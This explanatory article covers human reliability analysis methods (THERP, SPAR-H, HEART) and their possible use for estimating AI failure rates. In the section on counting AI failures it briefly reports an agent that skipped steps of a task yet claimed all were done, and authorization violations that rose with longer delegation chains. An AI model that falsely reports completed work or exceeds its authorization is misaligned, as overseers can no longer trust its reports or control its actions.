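# Performance-shaping factors and context-dependent AI failure rates

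## How reliability analysts adjust error probabilities for conditions

Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people will fail at defined tasks, such as starting a backup pump during an accident. It developed largely in the nuclear power industry, and analysts now also use it in aviation, healthcare and the oil industry. They usually start with a base error probability for the type of task, then adjust it for performance-shaping factors, which are working conditions such as how much time the operator has, how readable the display is and how well the crew knows the procedure. AI systems also fail more often under some conditions than others, so the same adjustment might work for them.

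### Why a risk assessment needs a number for each human failure

Probabilistic risk assessment traces the sequences of failures that could lead a complex system to a bad outcome and estimates how often that outcome will occur. The approach gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and waste management industries have since adopted it (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*).

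Analysts draw event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of a cooling pump, and branches at each later point where a safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from one failed safeguard and uses AND and OR links to break it down into the smaller failures, including human errors, that could have caused it.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a plant loses its main cooling pump once in a hundred years on average, that the backup fails to start automatically 2 times in 100, and that the operators then fail to start it by hand 2 times in 1,000. The whole sequence has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.002, or 4 in 10 million per year. Analysts can't calculate this frequency without the operators' failure probability. They need the probability of failure given that two things have already gone wrong, when the operators are likely to be hurried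 and confused.

The analyst also has to define the failure before assigning it a probability. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, says the definition should contain the boundary of the action, the criterion for success, the meaning of failure, the link to the risk model, and whatever the event excludes. These choices can affect the estimate. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had the AI model Claude Opus 4.1 analyse an accident in which a steam-generator tube ruptures in a nuclear plant. The analysis treated cooling the reactor's coolant and lowering its pressure as two separate human failures. An expert reviewer objected that analysts commonly model them as one, because the operators alternate between the two actions and each affects the other. Modelling them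 separately counts two chances to fail, which could change the total probability of failure.

### The multiplier form

A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error on a defined task: 3 misread gauges in 1,000 readings give 0.003. The nominal error probability, P0, is the value an analyst assigns to the task before taking any condition into account. A multiplier is the number by which a factor, at a given level, raises or lowers that value. The general form is

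P = P0 × M1 × M2 × ...

with one M for each factor. Take the manual pump start again, with P0 = 0.002. If the analyst's table gives a multiplier of 5 for barely adequate time and 3 for badly labelled controls, then P = 0.002 × 5 × 3 = 0.03. In the event tree this raises the frequency of the sequence from 4 to 60 in 10 million per year, with no change to any piece of hardware. A favourable condition, such as plenty of time, has a multiplier below 1.

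Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, describe three established methods, SPAR-H, HEART and CREAM, that each start with a nominal error probability and adjust it for context factors. The methods differ considerably in their factors, numbers and arithmetic. One could dispute whether a nominal value means anything, since people always perform tasks under some conditions.

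Plain multiplication can also give a probability above 1. With P0 = 0.1, the same two factors, which multiply to 15, give 1.5. One remedy is to multiply the odds, p/(1 − p), by a number called the condition's odds ratio. Multiplying odds of 0.111 by 15 gives 1.67, which is a probability of 0.625. When errors are rare, the two calculations nearly agree (0.029 against 0.03 for the pump), so an analyst studying well-trained operators can often ignore the difference. The difference matters more for an AI system that fails a third of its tasks, because any multiplier above 3 would push the probability above 1.

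The form goes back to THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain described early versions in reports for the Sandia Corporation in 1963 and 1964. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full-scale risk assessment of American nuclear plants, included estimates of human error. In 1983 Swain and Guttmann published the THERP handbook for nuclear control rooms. Skogstad and colleagues point out that analysts still cite its numbers, in other industries and with equipment newer than any 1983 control room had.

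Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *KRAIL*, place THERP in a first generation of methods, from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, which estimated error probabilities from static models. Second-generation methods, such as CREAM, date from the early 1990s. They start from an operator's thinking during an emergency (detection, diagnosis, decision) and try to explain the error as well as quantify it. The division isn't strict, though. Some classifications put SPAR-H, which dates from 2005, in the second generation, even though it keeps the simple multiplication.

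### What counts as a failure of an AI component

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. It generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another, usually with some randomness, so the same input can give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The prompt is the instruction for a particular interaction. The context, which is limited in size, is everything the model has to work from at a given moment. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) counts the user's prompts, the model's own replies and its exchanges with other software as part of the context.

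An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools and taking the results of its earlier steps as new input. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and retries. An AI component is a trained model, with its instructions and tools, that performs a defined function inside a larger system.

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability of software failure on demand as failed demands divided by total demands. The formula for human error probability has the same form. The hard part is deciding what counts as a demand. A workable choice is one run of a defined task, from a fixed starting state until the agent stops or reaches a limit. The run is a failure if the result misses a criterion written down beforehand. Slips that the agent corrects along the way do not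 count as failures.

Counting failures per step instead of per task would change both the failure rate and the multiplier. If a task takes 20 steps, and each fails independently 1 time in 100 with no chance of recovery, the task fails 18% of the time. A condition that doubles the failure rate of each step raises the task's failure rate to 33%, a multiplier of 1.8.

A condition's multiplier depends as much on the criterion for failure as on the unit. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that carries out only the first and last steps of a five-step cyber-attack but reports all five as done. This could count as one failure, or as two if the false report is counted separately from the skipped steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) has a separate level for failures of conduct, such as breaches of authorization, honesty, privacy or oversight. It also cites experiments in which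 authorization violations in some centralized hierarchies increased as delegation chains grew longer, even though the agents completed more of their tasks. The same condition can therefore have a multiplier above 1 on one criterion and below 1 on another.

### Three tests for a multiplier

A multiplier is useful only if an analyst can measure it in one setting and apply it in another. A condition that seems to affect AI failure rates must pass three tests to meet this requirement.

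Human data give some reason for caution about assuming that a condition has a stable effect across tasks and models. Xiao and colleagues reproduce experts' judgements of errors in emergencies from IDHEAS-DATA, a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission database. In these judgements, an inappropriate bias about the situation raised the probability of dismissing critical data from 0.0016 to 0.25, a factor of about 156. Much the same condition raised the probability of breaking off data collection too early from 0.00035 to 0.0082, a factor of about 23. The two factors differ nearly sevenfold, although they come from expert opinion rather than counts of errors.

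AI systems are also harder to assess because they keep changing. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the decision algorithms of modern AI as opaque and often in flux, because fine-tuning and new releases alter them. A multiplier estimated for last year's model may not hold for this year's. A fair comparison should also include odds ratios, since a condition that doubles a 5% failure rate cannot double a 60% one.

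The effects of different conditions can be hard to separate in an experiment. Long tasks tend to involve longer contexts, more tool calls and more chances to go wrong, so comparing long tasks with short ones measures the combined effect of all of these. An analyst who then applies separate multipliers for task length and context length counts part of the same effect twice.

Some conditions can be measured or controlled before a task runs. An engineer can count the tokens in a document, and whoever deploys the model can cap how long it may work on an answer. But deployers often don't know whether a question resembles anything in the training data, or whether an input comes from an attacker. When the level of a condition is unknown, analysts can guess how common each level is and take a weighted average. If 1 input in 100 is hostile and hostile inputs multiply the failure rate by 20, the average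 rate is 0.99 + 0.01 × 20, or 1.19 times the nominal one. This average may be adequate for estimating a yearly total, but it is little help in predicting the next run, and the estimate of 1 in 100 becomes the least reliable number in the calculation.

### Work on the transfer so far

Nobody seems to have published a validated table of multipliers for AI components. Seven searches of preprints and the open web on 4 December 2026 found none, but so few searches could easily miss a table in an industry report or under another name.

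Much of the existing work uses AI to help analysts estimate the probability of human error rather than AI error. In the KRAIL system of Xiao and colleagues, four language-model agents break a task down. The system then looks up a base human error probability in the Commission's data, and an expert accepts or corrects the inputs. The trial by Hildebrandt and Arigi was less encouraging. Their two expert reviewers found that the model's analysis skipped required steps, mixed terms from different methods and discussed "dominant failure modes" before calculating any probabilities. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys a wider range of uses, including AI that detects operators' errors in real time.

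The error probability is also a human's in studies of operators who take advice from AI. Skogstad and colleagues consider accounting for the AI adviser through existing factors such as interface quality, complexity or training. They also consider teamwork, if people ever come to see the system as more like a person than software, which seemed to them like science fiction in 2024. They concede that nobody set the existing values with such systems in mind, and think that new task types and factors would be ideal. An unsigned wiki page, *Performance Shaping Factors*, proposes several new factors, including the adviser's reliability and how well the operator's trust matches it. The page gives no values because, it says, no empirical data exist to support any. A companion page, *Report 5*, makes the same point about nuclear operations as of April 2026.

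Wisakanto and colleagues assess the AI system itself. Their framework focuses more on harm to society than on the error rate of a component, and where evidence is thin they recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over point probabilities. The advances they list do not include a table of multipliers, and two of their arguments weigh against having one. First, engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts and combine their known failure rates, as they can with the generators, lines and breakers of a power grid. Second, an AI system may discover new ways to fail, which would shift its failure probability over time.

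The first argument seems weak here, because human reliability analysis never examined how the operator's brain works either. Analysts count human errors at the level of the task, and they can count an AI component's errors the same way. The second argument is harder to answer, and because of it, any table would probably need a model version and an expiry date.

Incident reports can suggest which factors matter, but they can't supply multipliers, because they record errors without the number of opportunities for error, and a rate needs both. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system-related, contextual and cognitive factors, which would make a reasonable first list of candidates. The lack of conditional rates also weakens calculations that count AI as a second checker. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a researcher who spots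 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their misses are independent, 6% of hazards get past both. That figure would be higher for an unusual hazard that makes both of them worse, but nobody has the multipliers needed to calculate how much higher.

Bellay and colleagues come closest to listing performance-shaping factors for AI. They give an AI counterpart to each of the "dirty dozen", a standard set of twelve causes of human error. Fatigue becomes a decision that needs more context than the agent can process. Stress becomes an environment that changes faster than the model can respond, and pressure becomes favoring speed over reflection. They do not assign probabilities to any of these factors.

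Some of the pairs are suggestive, and a designer can at least set pressure, in this sense, in advance. Fatigue is a poorer match, because in people it builds up over a shift and carries over into the next task, whereas the same model with a fresh context starts the next task as it started the first. The definitions are also inconsistent. Pressure means haste in the table, but in the text it is the human counterpart of an agent that reports steps it never carried out, and an analyst could not rate a factor with two meanings or use it as a multiplier.

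## SPAR-H and its eight multipliers

SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, is a worksheet for calculating a human error probability. It has eight performance-shaping factors, each with a written definition, a short list of levels and a number for every level. A team at what is now Idaho National Laboratory released the first version in 1995, under another name, for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They wanted something quicker than THERP, which took considerable training to use. This section describes the 2005 version.

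### Filling in the worksheet

The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting conflicting instruments to deciding to act, and has a nominal error probability of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, for instance by pressing a button, and has a nominal error probability of 0.001. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both by default, because operators rarely act without some thought. The analyst calculates the two probabilities separately and combines them as P(diagnosis) + P(action) − P(diagnosis) × P(action). When both are small, adding them is close enough.

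Next, the analyst rates the eight factors. A factor gets a level other than nominal only if the analyst has enough information to judge it and believes it significantly affects the chance of failure. Otherwise its multiplier is 1. A task can therefore get a multiplier of 1 for procedures even if it has no written procedure, as long as the analyst thinks the operators don't need one.

The multipliers in the table are for a reactor running at power and come from the 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) reproduces them in full.

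| Factor | Level | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate | P = 1 | P = 1 |
| | Barely adequate | 10 | 10 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Extra | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Expansive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stress/stressors | Extreme | 5 | 5 |
| | High | 2 | 2 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Complexity | Highly complex | 5 | 5 |
| | Moderately complex | 2 | 2 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Obvious diagnosis | 0.1 | no such level |
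| Experience/training | Low | 10 | 3 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available | 50 | 50 |
| | Incomplete | 20 | 20 |
| | Available, but poor | 5 | 5 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Diagnostic/symptom-oriented | 0.5 | no such level |
| Ergonomics and interface | Missing/misleading | 50 | 50 |
| | Poor | 10 | 10 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit | P = 1 | P = 1 |
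| | Degraded | 5 | 5 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | 5 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Good | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Every factor also has a level for insufficient information, which has a multiplier of 1. Two levels, inadequate time and unfit, make failure certain regardless of the other ratings. A second worksheet, for a reactor at low power or shut down, differs only in giving a range of 0.1 to 0.01 for expansive time in diagnosis.

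Available time is the ratio of the time the crew has to the time the task requires. One could form a similar ratio for an AI model from its reasoning budget. Symptom-oriented procedures let operators keep the plant safe without knowing exactly what has gone wrong. Work processes is a catch-all for communication, supervision, planning and safety culture.

The analyst then multiplies the nominal value by all eight multipliers. In some cases, a correction formula replaces this product. The analyst also considers dependence, where one failure makes the next more likely. Whaley and colleagues regard dependence between whole tasks as the exception. They look for a psychological link, such as a crew that misreads the situation and carries that misreading into its next task.

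Finally, SPAR-H sets a floor of 0.00001, below which no single error probability should fall. Whaley and colleagues explain it with heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one per million hours. That risk is negligible beside an error probability of 0.01, but if the analyst calculates a probability of one in a million, it is as large as everything in the model, and there are many other unlikely events like it. An action with expansive time is already at the floor (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001), so no other favourable condition can lower its error probability.

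### A worked example

Suppose a crew has to work out that a backup pump has failed to start. They have barely enough time (×10), unexpected alarms are sounding (high stress, ×2) and several other systems are failing at once (highly complex, ×5). The combined multiplier M is 100, and 0.01 × 100 gives a raw value of 1.0, or certain failure.

The 2005 worksheet has a correction for cases with three or more negative factors, meaning factors with multipliers above 1:

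P = P0 × M / (P0 × (M − 1) + 1)

In this case, P = 1.0 / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1.0 / 1.99, or about 0.50. Starting the pump by hand under the same high stress adds an action error probability of 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, which hardly changes the total.

The result depends heavily on whether the analyst counts the three conditions as separate. Whaley and colleagues warn against letting one influence affect several ratings. If time is short only because the situation is complex, the analyst should count either time or complexity, but not both. Dropping complexity leaves a multiplier of 20 and a probability of 0.20. If the stress also comes entirely from the lack of time, only the ×10 for time remains and the probability is 0.10. Three analysts who agree on every fact about the crew could therefore report 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10.

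The result also depends on which manual is used. Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only when the raw value exceeds 1, regardless of the number of negative factors. The raw value here is exactly 1.0, so under their rule it would remain 1.0, twice the 2005 worksheet's answer.

### What the correction does to the odds

The formula looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning. Write D for its denominator, P0 × (M − 1) + 1. The probability of success is then

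1 − P = (D − P0 × M) / D = (1 − P0) / D

Dividing the probability of failure by the probability of success cancels D:

P / (1 − P) = M × P0 / (1 − P0)

The left side is the odds of failure after the adjustment, and the fraction on the right is the nominal odds. The correction therefore multiplies the odds by M, whereas the uncorrected worksheet multiplies the probability by M. In the example, the nominal odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 100 gives 100 to 99, so failure is slightly more likely than success.

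Treating M as an odds ratio keeps the error probability from exceeding 1 and gives nearly the same result as plain multiplication when errors are rare. For an action under the same three conditions, the probability is 0.091, compared with 0.1 from plain multiplication.

Because the worksheet switches between the two calculations when a third factor is negative, worse conditions can lower the estimated error probability. For a diagnosis with barely adequate time (×10) and a poor interface (×10), the correction doesn't apply, and the estimate is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Adding high stress (×2) raises M to 200 but triggers the correction, so the estimate falls to 2.0 / 2.99, or about 0.67.

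When the third factor is ×2, this happens whenever the first two have raised the probability of a diagnosis error above about 0.5. Most analyses will never reach that level, since Whaley and colleagues expect typical probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.1 for errors made after an accident has begun. But the combinations that do reach it are the ones an analyst would most want to rank correctly.

The 2005 rule also fails to correct some impossible values. Missing procedures (×50) and a poor interface (×10) give a diagnosis a raw value of 5, but the rule doesn't apply because there are only two negative factors. The 2011 trigger corrects this case, but it leaves a raw value of 1.0 unchanged while reducing a raw value of 2.0 to 0.67.

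Applying the formula every time would remove the anomaly. The two-factor case would be about 0.50, and extra stress would raise it to 0.67.

### Where the multipliers came from

Most of the adverse multipliers derive from the 1983 THERP handbook. The developers looked for a THERP task that seemed to match a SPAR-H level and compared its error probability with the nominal one. The clearest example is available time. Boring and Blackman report that THERP's probability of a control-room crew failing to diagnose an abnormal event is 0.1 with 20 minutes available, 0.01 with 30 minutes, 0.001 with an hour and 0.0001 with a day. The 30-minute figure became the nominal value for diagnosis, and dividing the others by it gives multipliers of 10, 0.1 and 0.01.

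SPAR-H based its complexity multipliers on THERP's error probabilities for responding to simultaneous alarms, which are 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. These became multipliers of 1, 2 and 5. The ×10 multiplier for a poor interface was based on unclear or ambiguous labels.

Other SPAR-H multipliers match THERP less closely. The THERP entry for incomplete procedures implies a multiplier of 10, but SPAR-H uses 20. For diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP gives an error probability of 0.25, while SPAR-H multiplies its nominal 0.01 by 5 to get 0.05. Boring and Blackman say that data on extreme stress are scarce, partly because collecting them would be unethical, and that SPAR-H balances crediting the operator against acknowledging the risk.

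A THERP entry usually matched either diagnosis or action, but not both. The time values are for diagnosis, and the complexity and interface values are for actions. The developers generally used the same multiplier for the other type of task. The THERP entries don't test the resulting assumption that barely adequate time has the same proportional effect on turning a valve as on interpreting alarms, even though the nominal error probabilities for the two types of task differ tenfold.

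Most of the levels for good conditions first appeared in a 1999 revision, although the 1995 version already had multipliers below 1 for experienced, well-trained operators and for good ergonomics in new or retrofitted plants. THERP had no ready formula for crediting such conditions, so the developers relied on expert judgment. Boring and Blackman say that these values have no direct link to THERP or to empirical data, and describe their effect as conservative and negligible. That description seems fair for the multipliers of 0.5 and 0.8, but odd for expansive time, which divides the error probability by 100, and for extra time and obvious diagnosis, which divide it by 10. Their own mapping also pairs these three levels with THERP entries, so the largest reductions appear better sourced than their general statement suggests.

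The developers took the values for fitness for duty and work processes partly from HEART and CREAM, because THERP had little on either. They also changed several multipliers between the 1995 and 2005 versions. The one for missing procedures rose from 10 to 50, and the one for poor crew dynamics, which became poor work processes, fell from 10 to 2 for diagnosis. These fivefold changes, made by remapping existing sources and by judgment, give a rough idea of how uncertain any single entry is.

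### Objections to particular values

Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, reviewed six of the eight factors while adapting the method for the petroleum industry. They noticed that the developers had skipped THERP's entry for 10 minutes, which falls between the entries for one minute and 20 minutes and has an error probability of 0.50. Laumann and Rasmussen think this entry fits "barely adequate time" better, which would make the multiplier 50 instead of 10, and they note that Boring and Blackman give no reason for leaving it out.

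It is hard to say who is right because the definition of "barely adequate time" for diagnosis has changed. In the 2005 manual, it means that two-thirds of the average time required is available. In the 2011 guidance, it means that the available time equals the required time. The multiplier is 10 in both cases, though a crew with two-thirds of the time it needs is presumably more likely to err than a crew with all of it.

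Laumann and Rasmussen also find the 0.01 multiplier for expansive time very optimistic, and would drop the level. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly supports their view. Whaley and colleagues cite it as a case where operators had many hours and still made mistakes. More time helps a crew that is still looking for the answer, but it may not help if the crew believes it already has one.

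Laumann and Rasmussen consider the ×10 diagnosis multiplier for low experience far too low, given how much importance HEART and the industry attach to training. They suggest ×50 for operators with no training on the task. They also find it illogical that missing procedures have a multiplier of 50 while ignored procedures, which fall under poor work processes, have only 5, since operators are working without a procedure in both cases.

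They make the opposite criticism about fatigue. They suggest a multiplier of 1.3 for a task on the night shift, based on a meta-analysis by Folkard and Lombardi that found 27.9% more incidents on night shifts than on morning shifts. SPAR-H has no level between nominal fitness and degraded fitness, which has a multiplier of 5. Whaley and colleagues say the degraded level might suit someone working in the early hours. Incidents across a whole shift aren't the same as errors on one task, so 1.3 may be too low for a difficult diagnosis. Still, the 1.3 is based on shift data, while the 5 was adjusted from a value in HEART.

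Laumann and Rasmussen call their suggestions work in progress, and most of their replacement numbers are also judgments. Their case is strongest where they show that the existing table contradicts itself or its sources, and they give weaker evidence for any particular new value.

### Tests against observed errors

In *Human Error Data Collection and Comparison with Predictions by SPAR-H*, Liu and Li (2014) tested SPAR-H by creating its conditions in a microworld, a simplified computer simulation of a work setting, and counting errors. They examined four factors (task complexity, time availability, experience and time pressure) and compared the error rates under different combinations with SPAR-H's predictions.

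People made more errors than SPAR-H predicted under the different combinations. The multipliers may not be the cause, because if the nominal probabilities were too low for the microworld's tasks, every prediction would be too low even with perfect multipliers. The relative effects of the factors are a better test of the multipliers, and the effects of experience/training and of stress matched SPAR-H's "to some extent".

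Two other findings are harder to fit into a fixed table of multipliers. Liu and Li found that the effect of complexity on errors depended on how much time and experience people had, but SPAR-H multiplies by 5 for high complexity whether the operator is a hurried novice or an expert with time to spare. They also found that time availability affected errors through time pressure. SPAR-H counts actual time as one factor and perceived time pressure as part of another, stress, so an analyst who raises both multipliers for the same deadline may count one effect twice.

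*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) used a more realistic setting than a microworld, comparing the predictions of human reliability methods with data from HAMMLAB, a control-room simulator in Norway. But few crews are available for simulator studies, and most nominal errors are rare. Suppose 20 crews each attempt a task once. The chance that none of them fails is 98% if the true error probability is 0.001 and 82% if it is 0.01. A run without failures would therefore be weak evidence for one value over the other, although they differ by a factor of 10. A prediction of 0.50 would be easier to check with 20 crews, so simulators are better suited to testing the worst conditions in the table than the nominal and favourable ones.

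### The developers' defence

Boring and Blackman leave open whether the experiments will support the arithmetic. They repeat a concession from the 2005 manual that the data behind the multipliers "may not function in the multiplicative manner prescribed by the method", and that the factors may not act independently. They consider it important to study further how well the many possible combinations reflect real performance.

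Boring and Blackman defend the approach mainly on practical grounds. THERP required analysts to match a new task to one of its listed tasks, and the match was often poor. With eight general factors, an analyst can describe a task that no handbook lists, and the two believe this makes different analysts more likely to agree. Boring and Blackman say that the approach does not guarantee valid error probabilities, and they recommend checking the results against the plant's history, other analyses and the opinion of people who know the work.

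SPAR-H is flexible, but the claim about agreement is less secure. Laumann and Rasmussen argue that the overlapping definitions make analysts less consistent, and report that analysts' ratings of time and stress correlate at 0.67 for diagnosis. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) take up this problem in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*. Checking results against plant history is sensible, but it works best for errors common enough to have a history. For a rare error during an accident, analysts may have little to compare the worksheet with except another method that also relies on THERP.

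The NRC has published a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA. It divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, and calculates error probabilities from compiled human error data.

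## HEART and its error-producing conditions

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker to apply than THERP and isn't tied to nuclear plants. Jeremy Williams proposed it in 1985 as a way for engineers to estimate the chance of human error and improve the systems they were designing. British nuclear plants adopted it in their risk assessments in the early 1990s. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) lists later uses in healthcare, rail, aviation and offshore engineering.

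In HEART, the analyst picks the closest of nine general task descriptions, which supplies the nominal error probability. The analyst then goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions (EPCs), HEART's name for performance-shaping factors, and judges how much of each one's maximum effect applies. HEART doesn't break the task down as THERP does, or separate diagnosis from action as SPAR-H does.

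### The nine task types

*Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006) gives these values for the task types, with ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Type | Task | Nominal error probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35–0.97 |
| B | Shift or restore a system in a single attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14–0.42 |
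| C | Complex, needing much comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
| D | Fairly simple, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 |
| E | Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 |
| F | Shift or restore a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
| G | Completely familiar, done several times an hour by an expert with time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |
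| H | Respond to a system command with help from an automated supervisory system | 0.00002 | 0.000006–0.0009 |
| I | None of the above | 0.03 | 0.008–0.11 |

HEART's highest nominal value is 27,500 times its lowest, so the choice of task matters far more than in SPAR-H, whose two nominal values differ tenfold.

HEART's nominal values assume perfect conditions, but some of its task descriptions already include adverse ones. Type A tasks are unfamiliar and hurried, and type D tasks are rushed or given little attention. An analyst who chooses type A and then adds the error-producing conditions for unfamiliarity and shortage of time counts both twice.

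The ranges for the most reliable task types are also strange. The upper limit for type G (0.009) is higher than the one for type F (0.007), although G's nominal value is less than a seventh of F's. For type H, the upper limit is 45 times the nominal value. The estimates for very reliable work are apparently much less certain than the nominal values alone suggest.

### The strongest conditions

Each condition has a maximum multiplier. These are the ten largest in the list that Chandler and colleagues reproduce:

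| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | 17 | The situation is important but rare or new to the operator |
| Shortage of time | 11 | Too little time to detect and correct an error |
| Low signal-to-noise ratio | 10 | The relevant information is hard to pick out |
| Easy override | 9 | Operators can too easily suppress information or safety features |
| Spatial and functional incompatibility | 8 | The layout or controls don't work as people expect |
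| Model mismatch | 8 | The operator and the designer have different ideas of how the system works |
| Irreversibility | 8 | There is no obvious way to undo a mistake |
| Channel overload | 6 | Too much information arrives at once |
| Technique unlearning | 6 | The operator must drop an old technique for one with an opposing philosophy |
| Knowledge transfer | 5.5 | The operator must carry knowledge from one task to another without loss |

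The multipliers fall quickly after these. Inexperience has a multiplier of ×3, unreliable instruments ×1.5, low morale ×1.2, and the operator's age, the last condition on the original list, only ×1.02. NARA, an adaptation of HEART for nuclear plants, keeps only 18 conditions.

Every condition also comes with a remedy, hence the "reduction" in the method's name. For irreversibility, the remedy is to let operators reverse an error easily, preferably with the same control that caused it. For channel overload, it is to present single events no faster than three per second. These remedies are useful even to an engineer who doesn't trust the multipliers.

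All the multipliers are above 1, so HEART, unlike SPAR-H, cannot lower its error estimate when conditions are unusually good. In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) describe interviews they conducted for the NRC with developers of several methods. The interviewee on HEART said that good conditions matter, but that evidence of how much was very difficult to find.

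### The formula and an example

The analyst gives each condition a proportion between 0 and 1. The effect of the condition is then

effect = (maximum − 1) × proportion + 1

A proportion of 0 gives an effect of 1, which changes nothing, and a proportion of 1 gives the full multiplier. The analyst multiplies the nominal value by all the effects.

Suppose operators have to bring a backup pump into service by following a written procedure, with some checking. This is a type F task, with a nominal value of 0.003. The operators are short of time, and they have seldom seen the plant in this state. The analyst puts the proportion at 0.4 for time shortage and 0.25 for unfamiliarity.

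- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- Unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.25 + 1 = 5
- Error probability: 0.003 × 5 × 5 = 0.075

HEART has no set levels to choose from, as SPAR-H does, so other analysts could reasonably pick different proportions for the same crew:

| Proportion for time | Proportion for unfamiliarity | Combined effect | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.023 |
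| 0.4 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 51.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 187 | 0.56 |

The proportions in the first and third rows are all within 0.2 of the original analyst's, yet one row's estimate is nearly seven times the other's.

Choosing a different task type can change the estimate just as much. With the original proportions, type E (routine, rapid work) gives 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. Type D (simple work done in a hurry) gives 0.09 × 25 = 2.25, which is impossible for a probability, and the calculation also counts the hurry twice. Chandler and colleagues rate HEART's reproducibility as low because analysts may match the same task to different types. They rate its sensitivity as high because small changes in the task description or in the state of a strong condition can change the answer considerably.

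The interviewee on HEART was fairly relaxed about results above 1, saying that they generally indicate a serious problem and that finding the most influential factors matters more than precise numbers. That seems right for a designer who only wants to know what to fix, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to put a number into an event tree. HEART has no correction step of its own, though the formula from the SPAR-H worksheet would reduce the 2.25 to 0.71.

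The range to report around the final estimate is also unclear. Bell and Williams say that HEART provides a way to calculate its bounds, whereas Chandler and colleagues find no instructions for changing a task's bounds once conditions apply. The obvious approach, multiplying both ends of the type F range by 25, gives 0.02 to 0.175, but this covers only the uncertainty in the nominal value and treats the two proportions as exact.

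### What the proportion means

Sources disagree about what the analyst's proportion represents. Chandler and colleagues treat it as the state of the condition, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. Baweja and colleagues describe it as essentially the likelihood that the condition exists, such as a 30% chance that it applies to the scenario. Bell and Williams refer to the proportion of the condition that applies when someone performs the task, which sounds more like a degree than a likelihood, though the wording is ambiguous.

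Both interpretations give 0.075 in the example, but they describe different situations. If the proportions are degrees, the crew is somewhat hurried and somewhat unfamiliar with the situation every time, and the error probability is 0.075 on each occasion. This interpretation also assumes the effect grows linearly, so half the maximum time shortage adds half the maximum effect. But a crew might cope well until time gets very short and then fail abruptly.

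If the proportions are probabilities, each condition is either fully present or absent, and the formula gives the average of the two cases. Assuming the conditions occur independently, there are four possibilities:

| Conditions present | Share of occasions | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 0.003 |
| Shortage of time only | 30% | 0.033 |
| Unfamiliarity only | 15% | 0.051 |
| Both | 10% | 0.561 |

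The average is again 0.075, but about three-quarters of it comes from the one occasion in ten when both conditions are present, so an analyst who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on those occasions. The average also depends on the conditions being independent. If time were always short whenever the situation was unfamiliar, both conditions would be present on 25% of occasions and the average would rise to about 0.15, even though each condition would be no more common than before.

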